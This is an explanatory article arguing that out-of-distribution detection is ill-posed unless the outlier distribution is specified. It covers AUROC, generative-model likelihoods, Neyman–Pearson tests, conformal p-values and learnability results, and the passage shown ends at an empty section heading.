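# Why out-of-distribution detection is ill-posed without specifying what outliers look like

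## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a single input to a machine learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. For example, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, might receive a photograph of a house number. The classifier will output one of the ten classes even though none fits, possibly with a high probability. A detector is a second program that runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or fallback procedure can handle them.

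The classifier's own probabilities are a weak safeguard against unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They also gave the task its usual definition, predicting whether a test example comes from a different distribution from the training data. Their baseline detector still uses the classifier's probabilities, because these tend to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when they are too high on both.

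### The task as a hypothesis test

Call the distribution of ordinary data P, with density p. The training images are samples from P. An out-distribution Q, with density q, is any other distribution from which inputs might arrive. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, write the detector's job as a statistical test on one input x:

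H₀: x ~ P

H₁: x ~ Q, for some Q in a family 𝒬 that does not contain P

Flagging x means rejecting the null hypothesis H₀. Most tests of whether data fit a distribution use a whole batch, whose averages or spreads can be compared. Here there is only one image, and the decision must come before the classifier processes it. The alternative H₁ is also unusually broad, because it is a family of distributions that, unless restricted, includes everything except P.

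An outlier here is an input that comes from an out-distribution, whether or not it looks unusual. For example, a Q that produces only photographs of cats is an out-distribution for CIFAR-10, even though any one of its photographs might have come from P. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, instead keep "outlier" for points of low density under P, and blame part of the field's confusion on treating the two senses as one.

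### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector computes a number s(x), the detector score, from the input x and flags x when the score exceeds a threshold τ. Here, a higher score means a more suspicious input. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of outliers from a given Q that it flags. Statisticians call these the size and the power of the test.

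Suppose five ordinary images score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four outliers score 4, 6, 7 and 9. With a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags one of the five ordinary images and three of the four outliers, so the false alarm rate is 20% and the detection rate is 75%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all four outliers but raises the false alarm rate to 40%. Raising it to 8.5 eliminates false alarms but reduces the detection rate to 25%.

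The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the standard summary. It equals the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary input, with ties counting one half, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the outlier scores higher in 16 of the 20 possible pairs of one outlier and one ordinary image, so the AUROC is 0.8. Benchmarks often also report the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers.

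Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because if one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Papers also differ in which class they count as positive. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) and *DSDE* (2024) count ordinary inputs as positives, so their "true positive rate" is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector does not flag. The AUROC is the same under either convention, provided the sign of the score is flipped too.

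The detection rate and the AUROC both depend on Q. Using the same digit classifier and the same score, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.99 against uniform noise, 0.96 against handwritten characters from other alphabets, 0.90 against Gaussian noise and 0.85 against letters in printed typefaces. A detector's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the outliers are also reported.

### Likelihoods from generative models

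A detector can also score inputs with a neural network trained to approximate p, the density of P, and flag those that receive low values. The literature calls these values likelihoods, but Zhang and colleagues point out that in statistics, a likelihood is a function of the parameters with the data held fixed.

For continuous data, the likelihood is a density, which gives a probability only when integrated over a region. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 0.1, for example, has density 10 throughout the interval, though no probability can exceed 1. The probability of landing between 0.02 and 0.03 is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Density is therefore probability per unit of volume, so its value depends on the units.

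Four families of deep generative model supply likelihoods, by different routes.

Autoregressive models treat an image as a sequence of pixel values and predict each value from those before it. The likelihood is the product of these predictions, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. In common versions, each factor comes from a probability distribution over the 256 possible pixel values, so the product is an exact probability.

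Normalizing flows use an invertible function f that maps an image to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, where z has a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the density exactly:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes volume around x.

A variational autoencoder generates an image from a hidden code z, and its likelihood is an integral over all codes that could have produced x. Nobody can compute that integral for a realistic network. What one computes is a lower bound, using a second network that outputs a distribution r(z | x) over plausible codes:

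log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(r(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation runs over codes from r, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. The reversal can add fresh randomness at every step, as a stochastic differential equation (SDE), or run deterministically, as an ordinary differential equation (ODE). *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) treats these as two probabilistic models that share one network. For the SDE version, we can't compute the density at a given point, but we can estimate a bound on it by random sampling. The ODE version is a continuous-time flow, and *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) uses the change-of-variables formula to compute its exact likelihoods, up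 to the solver's numerical error.

Raw likelihoods are unwieldy, so researchers report bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so D = 3,072. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out images, or about 10,600 bits per image. An uncompressed image takes 8 bits per value, or 24,576 bits. These figures can be compared because, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains, the average negative log-likelihood of a discrete model is the number of bits that an ideal lossless compressor built on it would use. This is nearly true of continuous models too, if uniform noise is added to the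 whole-number pixel values. Dividing by D makes large differences in likelihood look small. For a CIFAR-10 image, a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is a factor of about 2³⁰⁷ in likelihood.

All these models only approximate p. Training picks the parameters that maximise the average log-likelihood of the training images, so the fitted density is close to p by that criterion, but not necessarily everywhere. Nalisnick and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 model gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than images of animals and vehicles. Much of the later dispute is about whether the problem is a poor fit to p or the use of a threshold on p to detect outliers at all.

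### The best detector for a known out-distribution

When somebody does specify a single Q, the theory is complete. Write C(x) for the probability with which a detector flags x, usually 0 or 1. The goal is to make the detection rate as large as possible while the false alarm rate stays within a budget α:

maximise E[C(x)] over x ~ Q, subject to E[C(x)] ≤ α over x ~ P

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, gives the solution: flag x when

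q(x) / p(x) > τ

with τ set so that the false alarm rate equals α, and a coin toss for inputs exactly at the threshold if need be. No other detector has a higher detection rate at that false alarm rate, and the same ratio is best for every α.

Flagging a small region of input space adds its probability under P to the false alarm rate and its probability under Q to the detection rate. The ratio q/p is therefore the gain in detection rate per unit of false alarm rate, so the detector should flag the regions with the highest ratio first, until the false alarm rate reaches α. Any other detector with the same false alarm rate flags some region where the ratio is below τ and leaves out some region where it is above τ. It would catch more outliers if it flagged part of the second region instead of an equally probable part, under P, of the first.

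Since the ratio is best at every false alarm rate, it also has the highest possible AUROC. So does any increasing function of the ratio, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs. Zhang and Wischik show that the probability that x is an outlier is one such function. If a share π of incoming inputs are outliers and R is the ratio at x, that probability is πR / (πR + 1 − π). With one outlier per hundred inputs, a ratio of 10 gives a probability of about 9%.

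A benchmark supplies samples of both distributions, so separating them is ordinary binary classification, which is how *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark version of the task. In deployment there are no samples of Q, so the numerator of the ratio can't be estimated.

### Why ordinary data fix one error rate and leave the other open

The false alarm rate is an average over P, and samples from P are the one thing that the builder of a detector has. Setting it takes a simple recipe. Hold back n ordinary inputs from training, compute their scores, and count how many score at least as high as the new input x. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the quantity

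u(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flag x when u(x) is at most α. If 999 held-out images are available and nine of them score at least as high as x, then u(x) = 10/1,000, or 1%. When x is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance of u(x) ≤ α is at most α. The argument assumes nothing about P, and nothing about the score either.

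The guarantee holds only on average over possible held-out sets, so an unlucky set can push the actual false alarm rate above α. Bates and colleagues construct a stricter version that holds for any stated fraction of such sets. The guarantee also requires the held-out data to match the ordinary data that arrive later. In the experiments of *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), drift between training data and ordinary test data gave detectors 1.94 times the intended false alarm rate. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that outliers hidden among the held-out inputs usually inflate u(x), so the test raises fewer false alarms than α allows and catches fewer outliers.

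More or cleaner ordinary data can address these problems, but it can't determine the detection rate, which is an average over Q. A detector can have a certified false alarm rate and still be worthless. For example, suppose s(x) is a random number drawn independently of the image. When α is 5%, the recipe still delivers a false alarm rate of 5%, but the detection rate is also 5% for every Q.

Developers commonly use some other dataset as a stand-in for typical outliers and tune the detector on it. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that performance can vary a good deal with the dataset chosen. We would expect this if the choice supplies information that the ordinary data lack.

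### What "ill-posed" means

Mathematicians call a problem well-posed when it has exactly one solution and small changes in the data change that solution only slightly. Out-of-distribution detection has no unique solution, even when p is known exactly. A toy example with single numbers instead of images shows this. Let P be the standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and consider three kinds of Gaussian outlier: one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, one with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The narrow Gaussian follows an example of Zhang and Wischik. All three detectors below have a false alarm rate of 5%, and the other columns give their detection rates.

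| Flag x when it is | Outliers around 3 | Outliers around −3 | Outliers packed around 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.645 | 91% | about 0% | about 0% |
| further than 1.960 from 0 | 85% | 85% | about 0% |
| within 0.063 of 0 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 47% |

Each row is a Neyman–Pearson test for some Q, so no test does better against that Q. The top row is the best test against outliers around 3, the middle row against an equal mixture of outliers around 3 and around −3, and the bottom row against the narrow Gaussian. Many people would pick the middle row by instinct, which may well be sensible, but that choice assumes something about where outliers fall. More samples from P would not help us choose, because P is already known completely. The stated goal of flagging whatever did not come from P does not help either, because all three kinds of outlier fit that description. Zhang and colleagues prove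 a general result of this kind, that every test does no better than chance against some out-distribution. Many detectors are consistent with the data and the goal, each optimal for a different Q, so choosing among them requires a statement about Q.

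## Why can no detector be best against every kind of outlier?

Even with only four possible inputs, no detector is best against every kind of outlier. Let P produce a with probability 0.4, b with 0.3, c with 0.2 and d with 0.1, and suppose we allow a false alarm rate of at most 10%. A detector that flags only d reaches that limit. It catches every outlier from a source that produces only d, but none from a source that produces only a. Flagging a every time would give a false alarm rate of 40%, so the most we can do to catch outliers at a is to flag it at random a quarter of the time. That detector catches 25% of the outliers at a and none of those at d.

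No single detector achieves both results, because each of them takes the entire budget. If C(a) is the probability with which a detector flags a, and so on for the other inputs, the budget is

0.4 C(a) + 0.3 C(b) + 0.2 C(c) + 0.1 C(d) = 0.1

C(a) is also the detection rate against outliers that are always a. The budget therefore fixes a weighted average of four detection rates, and a detector can raise one only by lowering another. Flagging common inputs uses more of the budget. Raising the detection rate at a by one percentage point uses as much of it as raising the rate at d by four points.

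In general, if two detectors have the same false alarm rate but treat ordinary inputs differently, each beats the other against some outliers. Suppose the first did at least as well as the second against every Q. Some Qs produce only a single input, or only inputs from a tiny region, so the first would have to flag every input at least as often as the second does. If it flagged any of them more often, its false alarm rate would be higher, unless P never produces those inputs. The two detectors would therefore have to treat ordinary inputs the same way. Since they don't, neither is what statisticians call uniformly most powerful. A detector can flag inputs that P never produces without raising its false alarm rate, and one reply to the whole argument is that outliers are always inputs of this kind.

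### Hiding among the accepted inputs

A deterministic detector that doesn't flag every input will completely miss some kinds of outlier. If the outlier distribution Q produces only inputs that the detector accepts, the detection rate is zero.

Such a Q can be close to P, for example the ordinary data with the flagged inputs removed. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this Q has density p(x)/0.95 on A and zero elsewhere, so its samples are ordinary images without the 5% that have the most suspicious scores. Q can also be far from P, for example a source that repeats one accepted image.

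Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, a paper that mainly proposes a detector built on a network's gradients, prove a "no free lunch" theorem along these lines. According to the theorem, for any detector and any P there is an out-distribution against which the detector does no better than random guessing. They measure performance by the error rate when half of the inputs are outliers, which is

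½ (1 + false alarm rate − detection rate)

Guessing gives one half, so the theorem needs only a Q whose detection rate is no higher than the false alarm rate. However, neither the statement nor the proof requires Q to differ from P. Q = P meets the condition trivially because the two rates are then equal, but failing to tell P from itself is not a flaw in a detector. Choosing a Q that produces only inputs the detector accepts fixes the theorem. The detection rate is then zero, and at a false alarm rate of 10% the detector errs on 55% of inputs. The corrected version has one harmless exception, a P that always produces the same input, because a detector can accept that input and flag everything else.

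All of this assumes that the builder of the detector knows P exactly. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that a detector cannot be learned from samples when P and Q may be any pair of distributions.

### Outliers that no threshold can separate

The blind spot in the two-line proof depends on the threshold. If the threshold is lowered, the detector will flag some of the inputs that Q produces. Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it gives a single Q for which the detector fails at every threshold.

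The proof relies on the fact that a score discards information. Many different images can have the same score, and a detector that looks only at the score can't tell them apart. To construct Q, draw an ordinary input and compute its score s. Then replace the input with another that has the same score, but draw the replacement from a different distribution than P would use. In symbols,

q(x) = p(s) · q(x | s), where s = s(x) and q(x | s) differs from p(x | s)

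Zhang and colleagues obtain the different distribution by reweighting. For each score, they make some of the inputs that share it rarer by a fixed factor, then rescale so that the score is as common as before. Suppose half of the ordinary photographs with a given score show daylight and half show night. Halving the weight of the daylight photographs and rescaling gives a Q in which a third of the photographs with that score show daylight and two thirds show night. Q differs from P, but its scores have exactly the same distribution. Any rule that uses only the score therefore flags the same share of outliers as of ordinary inputs, and the AUROC is 0.5.

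The proposition requires only that, for some set of scores with positive probability under P, knowing the score leaves more than one input possible. With the four inputs above and the score 1/p(x), this condition fails, because each input has its own score and so only P produces this distribution of scores. If the probabilities were instead 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the condition would hold. A source that produces a with probability 0.8 and c with probability 0.2 would then have the same distribution of scores as P, though it never produces b or d.

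For images, the condition that several inputs share a score is easy to satisfy, since one number has to summarise 3,072 pixel values. A designer could avoid it by giving every possible image a different score, but that would not help much. In the original four-input example, every input has its own score, and the AUROC is still 0.2, well below chance, when the outliers are always a. Using more scores doesn't remove the problem either, because the proof also works for a list of ten scores, provided that several inputs share the whole list. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates the proposition with the condition made explicit, and adds that the same score cannot detect at least two different out-distributions.

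Zhang and colleagues use the proposition to conclude that every score trades power against some outliers for power against others. Strictly, that conclusion also needs the budget argument, because even if every detector has a blind spot, one detector could still do better than another everywhere outside it.

Their example uses points in the plane. P consists of two independent standard Gaussian coordinates, so its density depends only on the distance from the origin. A sample from Q is a point drawn from P, with the sign of its second coordinate flipped if it lies in the upper left or lower right quadrant, so all of Q's points fall in the other two quadrants. A sample from R is a point drawn from P and moved onto the line where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. Neither operation changes that distance, so log p(x) has the same distribution under P, Q and R.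 Any detector whose score depends on x only through p(x), such as one that thresholds log p(x), therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 against both kinds of outlier, even if it uses the exact density of P.

Even a detector designed with full knowledge of Q has an AUROC of at most 0.75, because single points from Q look a lot like points from P. The ratio q/p is 2 in Q's two quadrants and 0 in the others, so the detector can catch at most twice as large a share of outliers as of ordinary points. Outliers from R can be detected perfectly, although the density score does no better than chance on them. A point drawn from P has zero probability of landing exactly on the diagonal, so a detector that flags the diagonal catches every outlier from R with no false alarms.

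### What larger samples change

Anyone who saw many points from Q would notice the two empty quadrants. If ten points come from P, the chance that all of them fall in Q's quadrants is 1 in 1,024. A test that receives ten inputs from one source, and flags the source if all ten fall in Q's quadrants, always catches Q and has a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The test has to use the quadrants, because a test that receives only the densities does no better than chance, even with ten thousand points.

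*USAD* (2026), which tests whether a batch of queries to a classifier contains adversarial examples, has the same limitation. The power of its tests tends to 1 as the batches grow, but only against the alternatives that its two statistics target. A third statistic can cover some other alternatives, but experiments with a three-statistic version showed that adding statistics doesn't necessarily improve power at realistic batch sizes.

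Statisticians have long studied the many-sample version of the problem as goodness-of-fit testing. The best-known test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, compares the share of observations below each value with the share expected under P, and rejects P if the largest gap is too wide. It is an "omnibus" test, meaning that it is used without a particular alternative in mind. *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) proved that every such test is still much better at detecting some alternatives than others.

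To see how a test can favor some departures from P over others, let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and consider small waves in its density. A slow wave makes low values more common than high ones, a faster one puts a bump in the middle, and so on through infinitely many faster waves. These waves are orthogonal directions in which the data could depart from P, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the interval. Janssen showed that for any margin, however small, and any limit on the size of the departures, a test's power stays within that margin of its false alarm rate except along finitely many directions. The same bound on the number of exceptions holds for every test.

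The underlying inequality gives a feel for the numbers. Janssen works in an idealised model with Gaussian noise, which describes what happens in large samples. Call the gain in a direction the largest difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate α for departures of size up to K. Then, summing over any set of orthogonal directions,

sum of (gain)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

For α = 5% and K = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.55. A one-sided test designed for a single direction would detect a departure of size K in that direction 64% of the time. No test can reach even 50% in more than 12 orthogonal directions, because each one would contribute at least (0.50 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.20 to the total. Among any 1,000 orthogonal directions, a test's detection rate is at most about 10% in at least one.

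The proof again relies on a limited total that must be shared among directions, here the variance of the decision to reject. Because the decision is yes or no, its variance is at most α(1 − α) when the probability of rejection under P is α. The gain in a given direction is the covariance between this decision and the likelihood ratio for that direction. Likelihood ratios for orthogonal directions are independent under P, so a decision with limited variance can't be strongly correlated with many of them at once.

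Larger samples help against any one fixed alternative. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will eventually detect any continuous distribution that differs from P, because n observations make a given departure √n times larger on the scale of K. It will even detect departures that shrink as the sample grows, as long as they shrink more slowly than 1/√n. For departures that shrink at exactly that rate, Janssen constructed a family of distributions for which the inequality above holds at every sample size. So with a larger sample, the departures that are hard to detect are subtler, and the test must still be more sensitive to some of them than to others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, is most sensitive to a shift in the median.

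An out-of-distribution detector gets little of this benefit because it receives only one input from the unknown source. Janssen considered his result unsurprising. He advised finding out which alternatives a test detects best and choosing a test that is good at detecting the departures the experiment might produce.

### Are the troublesome outliers contrived?

Hardly anyone expects to meet a source that produces only points on a diagonal, or only the ordinary photographs that a certain detector wouldn't flag. These distributions are constructed from the detector, whereas the outliers that people worry about arise independently of it, so there is no reason to expect them to be the ones it misses. Practice seems to support this. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, observe that detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks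 despite the pessimistic theory. They suggest that real data and benchmarks may have favourable properties, or that the samples are "average-case".

The objection that such outliers are contrived is fair, but some of the bad cases are mundane. If a security camera freezes and keeps sending one ordinary frame, the detector will accept every input it gets. Anyone who dismisses an outlier as contrived is also making an assumption about Q, the distribution of outliers. How much the objection matters depends on whether we care about the worst case, the average case or the ranking of methods.

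In some applications, the worst case is realistic. Intruders into a computer network, for example, try to look like ordinary traffic and can adapt to the detector. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2006), in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, treat detection as a game in which a player who knows P exactly builds a detector, and an adversary then picks Q. If the adversary may pick any Q, a deterministic detector guarantees nothing, for the reason already given. A randomised detector guarantees a detection rate equal to its lowest flagging probability. Since the flagging probabilities average to α under P, the lowest is at most α. The best strategy is therefore to give every input that P can produce the same probability α of being flagged, regardless of what the input is.

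El-Yaniv and Nisenson then restrict the adversary to distributions at a minimum distance from P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q ‖ P). (A minimum on the reverse divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), would not restrict the adversary, who could make it as large as necessary by almost never producing one of the ordinary inputs.) In the four-input example, sources that produce only a, b, c or d lie at distances of 1.3, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 bits. A minimum of 1 bit leaves all four available, so no detector can guarantee a detection rate above 10%. A minimum of 2 bits rules out the first two. With only this added assumption about Q, a detector that flags c 30% of the time and d 40% of the time guarantees a detection rate of about 28% for the same false alarm rate of 10%. Always flagging d still guarantees nothing, since the adversary can choose c.

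Averaging the detection rate over out-distributions still requires assumptions about outliers, because we have to choose how much weight each out-distribution gets, even if contrived cases would presumably get little. The average equals the detection rate against the corresponding mixture, which is itself a single out-distribution with its own Neyman–Pearson test. The table shows the average detection rates of three detectors for the four-input example, all with a false alarm rate of 10%.

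| Weight on outliers at a, b, c, d | Always flag d | Flag a a quarter of the time | Flag every input 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 10% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 17.5% | 10% |

With equal weights, flagging the rarest input is best. In the middle row, the weights equal the probabilities under P, so the mixture is P itself and every detector does no better than guessing. In the bottom row, flagging the most common input is better. Choosing equal weights also means assuming that outliers are equally likely to fall on any of the four inputs.

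Benchmarks draw their outliers from a few other datasets, so a method can rank first on one benchmark and lower on another. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) demonstrates this with two toy datasets in the plane, comparing a classifier's top probability with the distance to the nearest training point. In one dataset, the outliers lie far from both the ordinary data and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident on these outliers than on the ordinary points, and top probability has an AUROC of 0, the worst possible. In the other, the outliers lie close to the boundary, where the classifier is less confident, but also close to some stray ordinary points, which makes distance less useful. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared 40 methods on four image benchmarks and found none that was consistently best.

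Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, measured how easily such rankings change. They ran seven standard algorithms on 690 datasets and varied the selection of datasets, the algorithms' settings, the performance metric and the random seed. Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of the configurations. For a competitive algorithm, trying at most eight random configurations was enough to find one in which it won. They recommend using at least 200 datasets. The datasets differ in their ordinary data as well as their outliers, and the algorithms' settings also mattered a great deal, so we can't attribute all of the instability to the choice of Q. But we would expect such instability if different methods suit different outliers. Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing scores is useful only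 once the field has agreed on a family of out-distributions.

Of the other two algorithms in the experiment by Klüttermann and colleagues, one came first in only 1 of 1,016 configurations, and the other never came first. This is compatible with the impossibility results, which guarantee that a weak detector beats its rivals against some outliers, but those outliers may never appear in a benchmark or in practice.

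## Is it enough to assume that outliers never overlap with ordinary data?

The trade-offs described so far disappear if outliers always fall outside the support of P, the set of inputs that P can produce. A detector that flags every input outside the support then has a false alarm rate of zero and a detection rate of 100% for every possible Q, so nobody has to choose among out-distributions.

A detector that thresholds the true density of P works just as well. The density is zero for every outlier and positive for every ordinary input, so, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the detector has an AUROC of 1.

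Seleznova and colleagues agree that the task is ill-posed when Q is arbitrary, and restate it as finding the support of P. The best detector for a known Q compares q(x) with p(x), so whether it flags a given image can depend on Q, even though the classifier's prediction for that image does not. They argue that Q should not matter if we only want to know whether to trust the prediction. They therefore take P to be the distribution of inputs that the classifier can label correctly, and treat everything outside the support of P as an outlier.

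Defining outliers as the inputs a classifier mislabels makes the problem well-posed partly by changing it. Some inputs from the classifier's own training source now count as outliers because it gets them wrong, while a photograph from an unfamiliar source counts as ordinary if the classifier happens to label it correctly. Samples from the training source don't show where the boundary between ordinary inputs and outliers lies, because they include no examples from unfamiliar sources.

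### What overlap costs

Zhang and colleagues prove that if outliers fall in the support of P with positive probability, every test has a positive probability of error (their Proposition 2). A test with no false alarms must accept everything that P can produce, including the outliers that fall there. We can also say how large the error must be. For any detector,

false alarm rate + share of outliers missed ≥ ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

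Suppose the ordinary distribution P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outlier distribution Q is uniform between 0.9 and 1.9. Any detector's false alarm rate and miss rate then add up to at least 10%. The detector can flag everything between 0.9 and 1, which wrongly flags 10% of ordinary data, or flag nothing there and miss 10% of outliers.

The proposition needs a small correction, because the outliers on the diagonal in the earlier example lie inside the support of the Gaussian P, yet a detector can separate them perfectly from ordinary data. Error is unavoidable only when p and q are both positive on a region that has positive probability under both, which is how *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* defines overlap.

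When supports overlap, a wrong model of P can also detect outliers better than the true density. The best score is q/p, so a model whose density is proportional to p/q ranks inputs optimally for that Q. In the example with four inputs, if the outliers are always a, the true probabilities give an AUROC of 0.2, while a model that gives a the lowest probability has an AUROC of 0.8. This cannot happen without overlap, because the true density then separates outliers from ordinary data perfectly.

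Zhang and colleagues see such consequences as a reason to doubt that the relevant outliers overlap with ordinary data. But whether real image datasets overlap depends on the images in them, and an awkward consequence is not evidence about where outliers fall.

### Disjoint supports as an assumption about outliers

Requiring P and Q to have disjoint supports, meaning that they share no inputs, is itself a specification of Q. It excludes any source that only changes how often ordinary inputs occur, such as one that produces only photographs of cats or a camera that keeps sending the same ordinary frame. An engineer may be glad to exclude the cat photographs, which the classifier can handle, but would probably want to know about the stuck camera.

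The assumption also depends on how we model ordinary data. In the earlier example with three kinds of Gaussian outlier, P can produce any number, so the support rule flags nothing. Photographs have the same problem if we model sensor noise as Gaussian, because this gives every pattern of pixels some probability, however small. We could flag inputs that P almost never produces, but then we need a threshold for "almost never", and choosing it brings back the same trade-offs.

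Most deep generative models can't represent the edge of P's support, because their own support is the whole input space. An autoregressive model normally computes its probabilities for the 256 pixel values with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero. A flow that starts from a Gaussian gives a positive density to every image its invertible function can reach, which is usually every image. One of the model's level sets might still follow the edge of P's support, but samples from P alone aren't enough to find the right threshold.

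### Why samples don't reveal the support

Suppose we have 1,000 numbers that look uniform between 0 and 1. P may be uniform on that interval, or it may have a gap one millionth wide somewhere in it, with all the outliers at a single point inside the gap. In both cases, the supports of P and the outlier distribution are disjoint. A sample of 1,000 uniform numbers misses any given gap of that width with probability 99.9%, so we can almost never tell from the data whether the gap exists.

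To be sure of catching the outliers, the detector would have to flag nearly every point between 0 and 1 that is not in the sample. If there is no gap, it would wrongly flag nearly all ordinary inputs. A larger sample doesn't help, because the gap could be even narrower.

Garov and Chaudhuri use this construction to derive a lower bound on error. If a share π of inputs are outliers, then for every learning method there is a pair of distributions with disjoint supports on which the method's expected error rate is at least π(1 − π). With 10% outliers, the bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error rate of a detector that never flags anything.

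### When can a detector be learned?

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* studies a learner that knows which pairs (P, Q) are possible, receives samples from P alone, and picks a detector from a given class. The task is learnable if, as the sample grows, the learner's expected error rate approaches that of the best detector in the class, at a speed guaranteed for every possible pair. The share π of outliers is unknown and can take any value.

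Learning then requires a detector that comes as close as we like to the lowest possible false alarm rate F and the lowest possible miss rate M at the same time. In symbols, for every π and every possible pair,

min[(1 − π)F + πM] = (1 − π) min F + π min M

where each minimum is over the detectors in the class. If the class includes a detector that accepts everything and one that flags everything, the right-hand side is zero. When P and Q overlap, the left-hand side is positive, so the condition fails. In the example with two uniform distributions, the best detector flags the interval from 0.9 to 1 when more than half of the inputs are outliers, and accepts it when fewer than half are. Samples from P don't reveal which case we are in.

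AUROC does not depend on π, but overlap can still make it impossible to learn a score with the best AUROC. Learning is possible only if the best AUROC against a mixture of two out-distributions equals the average of the best AUROCs against each, weighted as in the mixture. With the four inputs, the best AUROC is 0.8 against outliers that are always a and 0.95 against outliers that are always d, an average of 0.875. Against an equal mixture of the two, the best AUROC is only 0.825, because no score can rank both a and d as the most suspicious input.

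Excluding overlap is not enough to make the task learnable, as the example with the gap shows. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* had already proved this for many classes of detectors with limited capacity, including typical neural networks, when there are infinitely many possible inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof holds for any detector. It also disproves a conjecture from the earlier paper's 2022 conference version, that the task is learnable if the class of detectors is learnable for ordinary classification and contains a detector that minimizes both error rates.

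Garov and Chaudhuri also relax the definition of learning. In uniform learning, a number of samples fixed in advance achieves a given accuracy for every possible pair. In non-uniform learning, the learner still eventually stops and achieves the accuracy, but the number of samples it needs depends on P and has no fixed limit. The table lists the main positive results from the two papers.

| Assumption about outliers | Assumption about ordinary data | Sample size known in advance? |
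|---|---|---|
| Disjoint from ordinary data | Only finitely many inputs exist | Yes |
| For each P, one detector is nearly best against all its possible Qs | P is on a finite list, and inputs are bounded | Yes |
| Disjoint, and spread over the rest of the input space at densities within known limits | Density within the same limits | Yes |
| More than a known distance τ from ordinary data | None | Only if ordinary data fit in a region of known size |
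| Disjoint, with a density of known smoothness | None | Only if ordinary data fit in a region of known size |
| Disjoint | Density of known smoothness | Only if ordinary data fit in a region of known size |
| Disjoint | Convex support and a density | Not in two or more dimensions |

Digital images meet the condition in the top row, since a CIFAR-10 image can take only 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, different values. With finitely many inputs, a detector can flag every input that was not in its training set, and its false alarm rate falls to zero as the training set grows. But even if P were uniform over only a million images, a training set of 50,000 would omit at least 95% of them, and the detector would flag all of those.

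The second and third rows make strong assumptions about Q. Requiring one detector to be nearly best against every Q that can accompany P rules out the conflict between outliers that makes the task ill-posed. The third row requires the density of an equal mixture of P and Q to lie between 1/b and b everywhere, for a known constant b. If the supports are disjoint, the density of Q must then lie between 2/b and 2b wherever P produces nothing, so Q cannot put all its outliers at one point or leave part of the remaining space empty. The result also requires a class of detectors that has limited capacity but contains a perfect detector for every possible pair of P and Q.

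### Outliers at a minimum distance

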